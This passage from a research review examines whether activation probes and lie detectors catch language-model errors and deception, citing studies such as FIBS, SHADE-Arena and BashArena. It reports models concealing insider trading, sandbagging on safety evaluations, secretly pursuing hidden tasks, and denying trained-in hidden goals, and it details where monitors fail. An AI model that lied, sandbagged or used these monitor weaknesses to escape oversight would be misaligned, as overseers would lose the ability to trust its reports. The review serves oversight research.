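where p is the share of problems solved. This gives 0.85 at 60% accuracy but only 0.64 at 84%. The success rates also come from just five attempts per problem for GPT-OSS, compared with 50 for the Qwen models. A problem that the model solves 90% of the time would still get a perfect score in 59% of such samples.

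AUROC doesn't have the same ceiling, and it also fell on the AMC problems as effort increased. For predicting whether the majority of five answers would be right, it was 0.79 at low effort, 0.74 at medium and 0.69 at high. The effect is therefore probably real but moderate.

The paper's more prominent figure, a fall in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64, is much less reliable. It is an average over three test sets, and most of the fall comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS solved 28 of them at high effort, so its AUROC of 0.375 depends on how the probe ranked the two failures. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the AUROC was 0.85 at low effort and 0.86 at high effort.

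The same two failures explain another of the paper's findings. A small neural network used as a probe had an average AUROC of 0.76 at high effort. The paper presents this as evidence that the signal survives in a nonlinear form, but the network beat the linear probe only on AIME and did worse on MATH and GSM8K.

Long reasoning should make success harder to predict from the question, because the outcome also depends on what happens during the reasoning, such as whether the model happens to try a good approach or corrects a mistake. A probe applied to the question can at best learn the probability that the model will succeed. Suppose a model solves half of the problems in a set 90% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. A probe that identified the two halves perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.66 for single attempts. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because the missing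 information doesn't exist yet when the probe is applied.

At every effort setting, GPT-OSS also wrote longer chains of thought on problems that people find hard, including many it could solve reliably. A long chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that the model is likely to fail.

Imperfect predictions can still help decide which model should handle a question. The paper reports that using probes to choose among five models and settings can match the accuracy of GPT-OSS at high effort on MATH for about 70% less money. But much of this saving doesn't require a probe. Sending every problem to GPT-OSS at medium effort would cost $11.78 and get 91.4% right, while the probes' choices cost $12.56 and got 92.1% right.

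### Whether a model's own activations are special

A question-only probe might detect something about the model, such as whether it has stored a certain fact. Or it might detect that the question is hard for any model, in which case another model's activations would predict the model's mistakes just as well. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by training probes to predict one model's success from its own activations and from those of other models that had read the same question. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

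On the full test sets, a model's own activations predicted its success little or no better than another model's activations did. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that had learned when Gemma succeeds would also predict Llama's success fairly well. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes, without retraining, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

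Among these questions, a model's own activations gave better predictions on the factual ones but not on the mathematical ones. The advantage on factual questions appeared between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the layers and generally grew after that. Ashuach and colleagues think it comes from the model retrieving, or failing to retrieve, a particular memory. For mathematics, they found no consistent advantage at any depth, either on MATH or on GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems. Since the advantage is missing on more than just difficult mathematics, the subject seems to matter more than the difficulty.

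The factual advantage is very small, though. They report it both as a difference in AUROC and as a share of the distance between the other model's AUROC and a perfect 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, averaged over layers, the difference was 0.034 and the share 6.8%, which implies

1 − AUROC(other model) = 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50

The other model's activations gave an AUROC of about 0.50, and Gemma's own gave about 0.53. On the factual questions where models disagreed, a model's own activations reached only about 0.53 to 0.61, even at the best layers.

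The selection of questions also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage. If Llama's activations indicate that Llama will succeed, they will be misleading about Gemma on every question where Llama succeeds and Gemma fails. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same selection gave the model's own activations no advantage in mathematics, but it may account for part of a difference this small.

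These experiments don't test whether probes transfer to other datasets, since each probe was trained and tested on the same one. For mathematics, they suggest that a model's activations before it answers contain little private information about whether it will succeed. If so, an operator who can't access the model's activations but has a record of its past successes and failures could predict its mathematical failures about as well by running the question through an open model.

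### Finding the step where a solution fails

If the outcome depends on what happens during the reasoning, a probe that reads the reasoning should have more information to use. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested whether such a probe could detect a wrong solution, identify the kind of failure, and find the step where it went wrong. They used 35,854 hard mathematics problems, and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote 144,000 solutions.

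To get labels, they split each incorrect solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and had the model continue afresh from about every second step, usually eight times and sometimes sixteen. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the value V_t of the solution up to step t. They then took the best value still to come:

V*_t = the largest V_s over all steps s from t onward

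A solution counts as lost at the first step where V*_t is 0.1 or less. If the values are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0, that is the fourth step. The dip to 0.3 at the second step doesn't count because the model could still recover.

This divides failures into problems that were beyond the model from the start, solutions lost at a particular step, and near misses that the model could still have rescued at the end. Their main probe is a small transformer that reads activations from two layers at every step, and they trained it only on whether the final answer was right. It misses a failure when it gives the wrong answer at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8-billion model, the results were:

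| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model from the start | 53% | 80% |
| Lost at a particular step | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% |

The high miss rates partly reflect the cutoff. Only about 17% of the solutions were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will seldom put the chance of success below 50%. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms. The difference between the rows is still a problem for oversight, because the probe was worst at detecting failures on problems that the model couldn't solve at all, or could no longer solve, where trying again wouldn't help.

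The initial difficulty of the problem doesn't explain why the probe missed lost solutions more often than near misses. It missed 79% of the lost solutions whose value never exceeded 0.25, and 82% of those whose value exceeded 0.75 at some step. The activations do contain information about the kind of failure, since a second probe, trained partly on the continuation results, ranked lost solutions and near misses in the opposite order. The two probes differed in several other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

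The main probe, which uses the models' activations, was also only slightly better at detecting wrong answers than a classifier that used eleven simple features of the written solution, such as how often it backtracks and where the final answer appears. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, while the classifier's was 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger.

Finding the step where a solution was lost was even harder. As a baseline, Subhnil and colleagues used a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length, since solutions tend to be lost about 70% of the way through. For the 4-billion-parameter model, this rule came within two steps of the correct step in 46.9% of cases. A probe trained specifically to find the step did so in 46.3%, and it didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the only probe they tested scored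 43%, compared with 50% for the rule.

It is unclear whether the activations lack this information or the experiment failed to extract it. Poor transfer isn't the explanation, because the probes were trained and tested on the same kind of problem. But the labels are noisy: a solution that still had a 20% chance of success would look lost 17% of the time, because all eight independent continuations would fail. The researchers also found that, for about half of the solutions, they had read the final step's activation from an earlier step. Averaging five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training schemes, so the probes may have detected a weak signal that the labels were too noisy to confirm.

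### Correctness probes on unfamiliar tasks

Operators can also judge an answer after the model finishes it. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from the end of a model's answer, using seven question sets. The probes transferred well among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but poorly to and from biology questions and two sets of arithmetic word problems.

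Azizian and colleagues attribute this to the angles between the probes' directions, most of which had a cosine below 0.5. They call such directions nearly orthogonal, which is misleading because a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and random directions in so large a space are much closer to right angles. Pairs of probes with more similar directions did tend to transfer better, but similarity accounted for only 35% of the variation in transfer.

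In their experiments with mixed training data, a probe trained on six of the tasks did poorly on the seventh, and so did more elaborate probes. But a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks did nearly as well on each as the separate probes. The activations therefore contain information about the model's mistakes, and one direction captures most of it on every task, provided that the training data include that task. The probes trained on six tasks failed to transfer mostly because the subject and format changed. The comparison doesn't isolate difficulty, so it can't show whether harder questions on the same subject would cause the same failure.

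They also tried to make the probes safe by raising the threshold for accepting an answer as correct, aiming to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a task missing from the training data. With ordinary thresholds, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method accepted 9% on average but rejected about three quarters of the right answers.

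Detectors of hallucination, meaning claims that are false or that a supplied text doesn't support, can do even worse. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on RAGTruth, which combines question answering, summaries, and descriptions written from structured data. Llama-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the descriptions and about half of the other responses. A rule that flagged every description and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.71. The leading detector, ReDeEP, reached 0.73 overall, but only 0.40 within descriptions, 0.64 within question answering and 0.58 within summaries. Much of its apparent success could therefore have come from recognising the task, the same problem that Sahoo and colleagues found with types of reasoning.

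When Dubanowska and colleagues applied detectors trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Simple linear probes did no better than specialised methods. Even on RAGTruth, linear probes trained and tested on the same task reached only 0.64 to 0.69, so there was little signal to transfer. The move to SQuAD also changed the task, the texts and the kinds of error, so the result is almost no evidence about the effect of difficulty.

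## Lie detectors trained on simple lies and tested on demanding tasks

A correctness probe predicts whether an answer is wrong, while a lie detector looks for statements that the model itself believes are false. Lie detectors could help on hard questions because researchers can sometimes determine what a model believes, and so whether it is lying, without knowing the right answer. But a model's beliefs can also be hard to determine, and researchers have mostly tested lie detectors on new kinds of lies and longer tasks, not on harder questions.

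### What makes a false statement a lie

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. The definition leaves out misleading but true statements, and it doesn't require any intention to deceive. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The preceding text clearly establishes the fact, as when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports.
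- The model gives one answer to a neutral question and the opposite answer when something in the prompt pushes it to.
- The model must have learned the fact in order to do well in training.

The evidence is often less clear than this suggests, because it can be hard to tell whether a model is lying. Asking a model to play a company's spokesperson may change what it represents as true, so an answer that contradicts the one it gives to a neutral prompt isn't necessarily a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, and also argue that some apparent deception is a reflex triggered by a cue in the prompt rather than a plan to mislead. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that about 25% of their labels changed when another language model rechecked them with full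 information about each case.

Training a model to lie doesn't guarantee that its false statements are lies either. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green might now believe it, or might produce the sentence by rote. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They also point out that showing a model has a hidden belief is itself a kind of lie detection, so researchers can build tests only from lies that some method can already detect.

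### From instructed lies to realistic deception

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues got their AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 from probes trained on very simple material. In one of their two training sets, Llama-3.3-70B reads a plain factual statement after an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. It doesn't use the last five tokens, so its input may cover "The blue whale is the" but not the words that make the statement true or false. The other training set consists of responses to simple role-playing scenarios.

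The tests were much more realistic. In one, the model concealed insider trading, and in another, it deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The probes worked in situations very unlike their training data, which is encouraging, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider current performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception".

In later work, Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported detection rates only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of its tokens, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, flagging more than the intended 1% of ordinary responses. The error doesn't affect the AUROCs.

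The probe may also detect the instruction to deceive instead of the deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports that probes could still distinguish instructions to lie from instructions to be honest when the probes read inserted replies that contained no answer.

A realistic lie can be about an easy question. To conceal insider trading, for example, the model only needs information about what it did a few messages earlier. The headline results compare different scenarios, so they don't show whether the probe does worse when the model lies about something difficult.

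### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, Hopkins and colleagues report a clear case of a detector failing on unfamiliar lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. The models denied abilities they had, changed their answers to please a user, or explained a choice without mentioning the hint that caused it.

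Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer "Did you lie?" with a single letter, so these detectors were not activation probes. On kinds of lies included in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than a model that was only prompted. The much larger Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 on its own lies with simple prompting and no fine-tuning.

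Most of the improvement came from the first 400 training examples, and more training didn't close the gap. Transfer depended on superficial similarity. A detector trained on models that denied an ability also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess moves, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

The fine-tuned models had to report the lie in their output, so their activations could still contain a general signal of lying. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. For example, it might choose an option because of a star next to it, then invent an explanation from the question alone. They also found that models were better at judging whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than at saying whether they themselves had.

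Activation probes can fail in a similar way, but the cause is easier to find. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used the honest-or-deceptive instruction method to train a probe on Gemma-2-9B. Its average AUROC across ten test sets was 0.689. On one set, where pressure in the prompt led the model to contradict facts it knew, its AUROC was 0.374. Probes trained on the test sets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception on nearly every set, but the original probe failed to transfer.

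They then varied the instructions used in training. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. Using the single probe with the best average on a small validation set raised the mean AUROC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each test set, from 23 trained with instructions about particular kinds of behaviour, raised it to 0.797. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use probes designed for those.

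The 0.797 is optimistic because each winning probe was picked using the test labels. An operator who doesn't know which kind of lie to expect couldn't choose this way. On the pressure test, even the best of these probes reached only 0.697. When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the same more varied instructions, median performance on their own test fell slightly.

### General and narrow directions

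*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* explains how probes can fail on unfamiliar lies even if a general truth signal exists. Ying and colleagues found that their factual probes missed sycophantic lies, but a single probe trained on all their datasets worked well on every one. They suggest that a model has some directions that track truth in general and others that track it only in one domain. A probe trained on one domain can pick up a mixture of both.

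To test this, they trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. Repeating this gave several directions that worked in every domain. After removing those directions, they trained a separate probe for each domain. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance elsewhere, so both general and narrow directions exist.

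They could also predict how well a probe transfers from one dataset to another. For probes with weight vectors a and b, they calculated

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1). These are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. But if the first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the formula gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The probes mostly agree because they give the same weight to the coordinate that varies most.

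This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. That is not very surprising, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe that gives nearly the same scores as one trained for the test will do nearly as well. Calculating the measure also requires that second probe, so it can't predict transfer to hard cases that nobody has labelled.

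### A much larger training set

If a general direction exists, training on many kinds of lies should help a probe find it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tried this on the largest scale so far with FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts end in a knowing falsehood. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For example, an assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Only the last reply determines the label, so admitting an earlier lie counts as honest. The data include all four combinations of answer and reply, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting the first lie or the word "No". In nearly all the transcripts, the text or common knowledge establishes the truth, so the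 researchers could use the same labels for every model.

They compared four designs, all of which read six layers. The simplest fits a linear probe to one token at each layer and averages the scores. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that reads every token in the final exchange, comparing tokens with one another and then layers with one another. A third, early-fusion covariance (EFC), summarises how the activations vary together across those tokens. On held-out FIBS data from Qwen3.5-397B, the linear probes at individual layers had an average AUROC of 0.925, and the axial probe had 0.998.

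For the main test, they used two collections of long agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. An AI agent works on a task with software tools, and in some runs it also has instructions to pursue a hidden task that the user didn't ask for. After each step, the researchers insert a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They run the probe on each possible answer and calculate

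score = (probe's output for "No") − (probe's output for "Yes")

If the probe gives 0.9 to "No" and 0.2 to "Yes", the score is the difference, 0.7, which suggests the denial is false. If something about the task raises both outputs by the same amount, say 0.05, the score doesn't change, so a fixed threshold still gives the same result.

The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, compared with 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the best probe had 98.0% and the best text monitor had 97.6%. The differences were larger at a false alarm rate of 1% per step. For Qwen3.5-397B, the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the hidden task began than a text monitor using Kimi K3 did. The text monitors couldn't read the agent's reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat chain-of-thought monitoring.

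Results kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to about 153,000. Every smaller sample drew equally on all 28 families, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more kinds of lies. Larger models also gave much better results than the smallest ones.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hopkins and colleagues, whose detectors gained nothing from combining datasets. The results may differ because FIBS is much larger and its probes read activations directly. The follow-up question may matter just as much, because it turns an unfamiliar task into a yes-or-no question about the model's conduct, and most of the training transcripts also contain such a question.

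The false alarm rates are less certain than the rankings. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold using steps labeled honest in the test itself, and an operator wouldn't have those labels. On BashArena, long tasks produced false alarms until the researchers asked a more specific question. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of using probes to label training data, found that false alarms could rise to impractical levels when a probe's training data didn't match the new task.

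The agent tasks are long and complicated, but the lies are simple, because the agent's instructions and actions show whether it did something the user didn't ask for. So the results are good evidence that probes can work on demanding tasks, but not that they can detect lies about difficult questions.

### Lies that the transcript doesn't reveal

*Telling FIBS* also tests lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text, because the same statement can be true from one model and false from another. Cooney and colleagues trained models to behave in a certain way and deny it. For instance, one model invents academic citations when asked about AI safety. Before counting a denial as a lie, they checked the model's written reasoning for signs that it believed it had the behavior.

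Their own probes did badly on these models. For a probe like that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, where guessing would score 0.50. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was the threshold for calling an answer a lie.

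Probes trained on FIBS did much better on seven of these models and an eighth trained for the new study. Researchers asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, sometimes naming its real goal and sometimes a different one. The probes had to separate the false denials from the honest ones without the model's reasoning. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics.

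The highest figure came from a model trained to promote a fictional cloud company only to enterprise customers. When the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false alarm rate of 2%. When the prompt identified a free user, the probe flagged 2% of the same denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't hold the goal in that context. If so, the probe is working properly, but an auditor who tests the model in the wrong context will miss the goal.

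This task may not need a probe. After asking "Did you respond truthfully?", the researchers also compared the model's probabilities for "No" and "Yes". This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, versus 0.908 for the axial probe. Both studies selected lies where the model's reasoning revealed its hidden belief, so they don't test a model that also hides its goal in its reasoning.

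Another test relates more closely to difficulty. The researchers asked models each MMLU question ten times in a neutral setting and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. They then added a hint pointing to a different answer and asked each hinted question up to 16 more times, to collect pairs of responses in which the model followed the hint in one and kept its original answer in the other. The probe had to detect whether the model was lying when it said it would have given the same answer without the hint. For Qwen3.5-9B and larger models in that family, the axial probe was nearly perfect, but so was the comparison of probabilities.

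Using the same question for the lie and the honest answer is a good control. But requiring ten identical answers removes many questions that are hard for the model. A question the model answers one way 90% of the time would pass the filter only 35% of the time. The remaining questions could still differ in how hard they are for people, but the main results don't separate them by that difficulty.

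### What longer tasks add

Conversation length alone can make lie detectors less reliable. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, put 5,202 simple true or false statements into conversations and tested probes on two 8-billion-parameter models. Probes trained on plain statements or short conversations worked well when the lie came at the end, but poorly when more conversation followed it.

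The probe more likely failed because it read only the last token, which no longer had much to do with the lie, than because the threshold had changed. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had already centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which should have limited any threshold problem. Adding a fixed closing request to consider truth and lies in the conversation greatly improved transfer. A request to count letters also helped, but less, so part of the benefit came from giving every conversation the same ending. The follow-up questions in *Telling FIBS* probably help for similar reasons.

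The direction that represents truth can also reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on yes-or-no questions about basic facts. They then gave Gemma 3 27B prewritten conversations in which an AI discusses its consciousness or claims spiritual powers. They measured the change by subtracting the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, then adding up the differences over all questions. For example, a question contributes 3 if the right answer starts at 2 and the wrong one at −1, but −2 if those scores later become −1 and 1, because the probe now scores the wrong answer higher.

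The total stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about the topic of the conversation, even though the probe's training data included conversations in which the model had to give the opposite of the true answer. A monitor tested only on general facts would therefore appear to work while misreading the relevant statements.

The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. They were also small after a clearly fictional story. When the model played both sides of an argument, the direction switched with the role. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the change to role-play rather than a lasting change in what the model knows. A few turns were enough to reverse simpler probes, so the content of a conversation matters at least as much as its length. However, they studied only a small number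 of conversations.

Long tasks also give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm. If each honest step has a 1% chance of triggering one and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in a 50-step task is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

Errors within a task are probably related, so fewer tasks would trigger an alarm than if errors were independent. But a false alarm rate that seems acceptable for single answers may still be too high for long tasks.

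### Whether any study varied difficulty

The main comparisons in these studies mostly change the kind of lie, the length of the text, or both:

| Study | Kind of lie | Length or format | Difficulty of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Not separated |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Not separated |
| Natarajan and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Not separated |
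| Cooney and colleagues | Varied | Varied | Not separated |
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Varied | Varied | Not separated |
| *Telling FIBS* | Varied | Varied | Not separated |
| Ichmoukhamedov and Martens | Held constant | Varied | Held constant |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Scripted role-play | Varied | Not separated |

Cooney and colleagues found that detection of prompted lies improved with model capability across 31 models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. But they tested each model only on trivia questions it could answer, so the trend doesn't show how detection changes as questions get harder for a given model.

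One study does vary difficulty, though it doesn't use probes. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of which people can contact which others and asked whether a message could get from one person to another. They made the problem harder by adding people. The prompts gave the models no reason to lie.

One of their measures is how often a model gets the full problem wrong but then answers a simpler part of it correctly. The other compares accuracy on problems where the answer is yes with accuracy on equally difficult ones where it is no:

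ρ = ln(accuracy when the answer is yes / accuracy when the answer is no)

If these accuracies are 90% and 45%, ρ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The full version also reverses the wording of the questions to cancel any preference for the word "yes". Both measures rose with difficulty for most models, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as growing deception.

They acknowledge that neither measure shows deception by itself, but they treat high values on both as strong evidence. A model that merely loses track of long lists could also score high on both. If it assumes a connection exists whenever it can't find a break, it would miss breaks in long lists but find them in short ones. Its answers would then be inconsistent and one-sided even though it never lied. The results therefore show that on harder problems, apparent lies become more common and harder to distinguish from mistakes.

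### The same lie about easy and hard questions

To isolate difficulty, researchers would need to have a model tell the same lie about easy and hard questions, after confirming that it knows the answers to both. They could do this as follows:

1. Choose questions on one subject and in one format, and sort them by how hard people find them.
2. Ask the model each question neutrally at least ten times, and keep only those it always answers correctly.
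3. Use the same instruction to get a lie about each question, and collect an honest answer to the same question. Every reply should have the same wording, such as "The answer is B", with each letter equally common among lies and honest answers.
4. Train one probe on the easy questions and another on the hard ones, then test both on new hard questions.
5. Set the easy-trained probe's threshold on honest answers to easy questions, and measure its false alarm rate on honest answers to hard ones.

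Comparing the two probes would help distinguish poor transfer from missing information. *The Truth Was Never Gone* similarly recommends reporting a frozen probe's results next to those of refitted probes.

Lies where the model says "I don't know" need an additional control. A model can lie this way only about questions it can answer, and it says the same thing honestly when it can't answer. A probe might therefore tell the two apart by detecting how hard the question is. It would then fail on the lies that matter most, where the model knows the answer to a very hard question.

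*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wording matters in such cases. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open models, which includes false denials of knowledge about hazardous subjects. On these, a standard probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12, while a rule that flagged every denial of knowledge reached 0.916 without reading any activations.

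They then built a direction from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denials. On replies with identical wording, this direction separated lies from honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. However, a text classifier could tell the two sets of training questions apart 95% of the time. A better control would use questions of similar difficulty and style, only some of which the model can answer.

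The experiment can't cover questions that the model is unable to answer, because a lie has to contradict something the model believes. It could cover questions that the model can answer only after reasoning in writing, where lying may be easier than telling the truth. A model that has to give a wrong answer to a long calculation can write any number without working out the right one. A probe for the intention to deceive might still detect this, but a probe that compares the answer with the truth would fail because the model never worked out the right answer. Researchers should therefore record whether the model did so before it lied.

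A rough first version could sort the MMLU questions from the hint test by school level or by how often people get them right. With 197 to 601 questions per model, this could reveal a large fall in AUROC, but not a small change in the false alarm rate. If a probe flags 3 of 300 honest answers, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. If it flags 30 of 3,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%. Checking a 1% false alarm rate on hard questions would therefore take thousands of honest answers.
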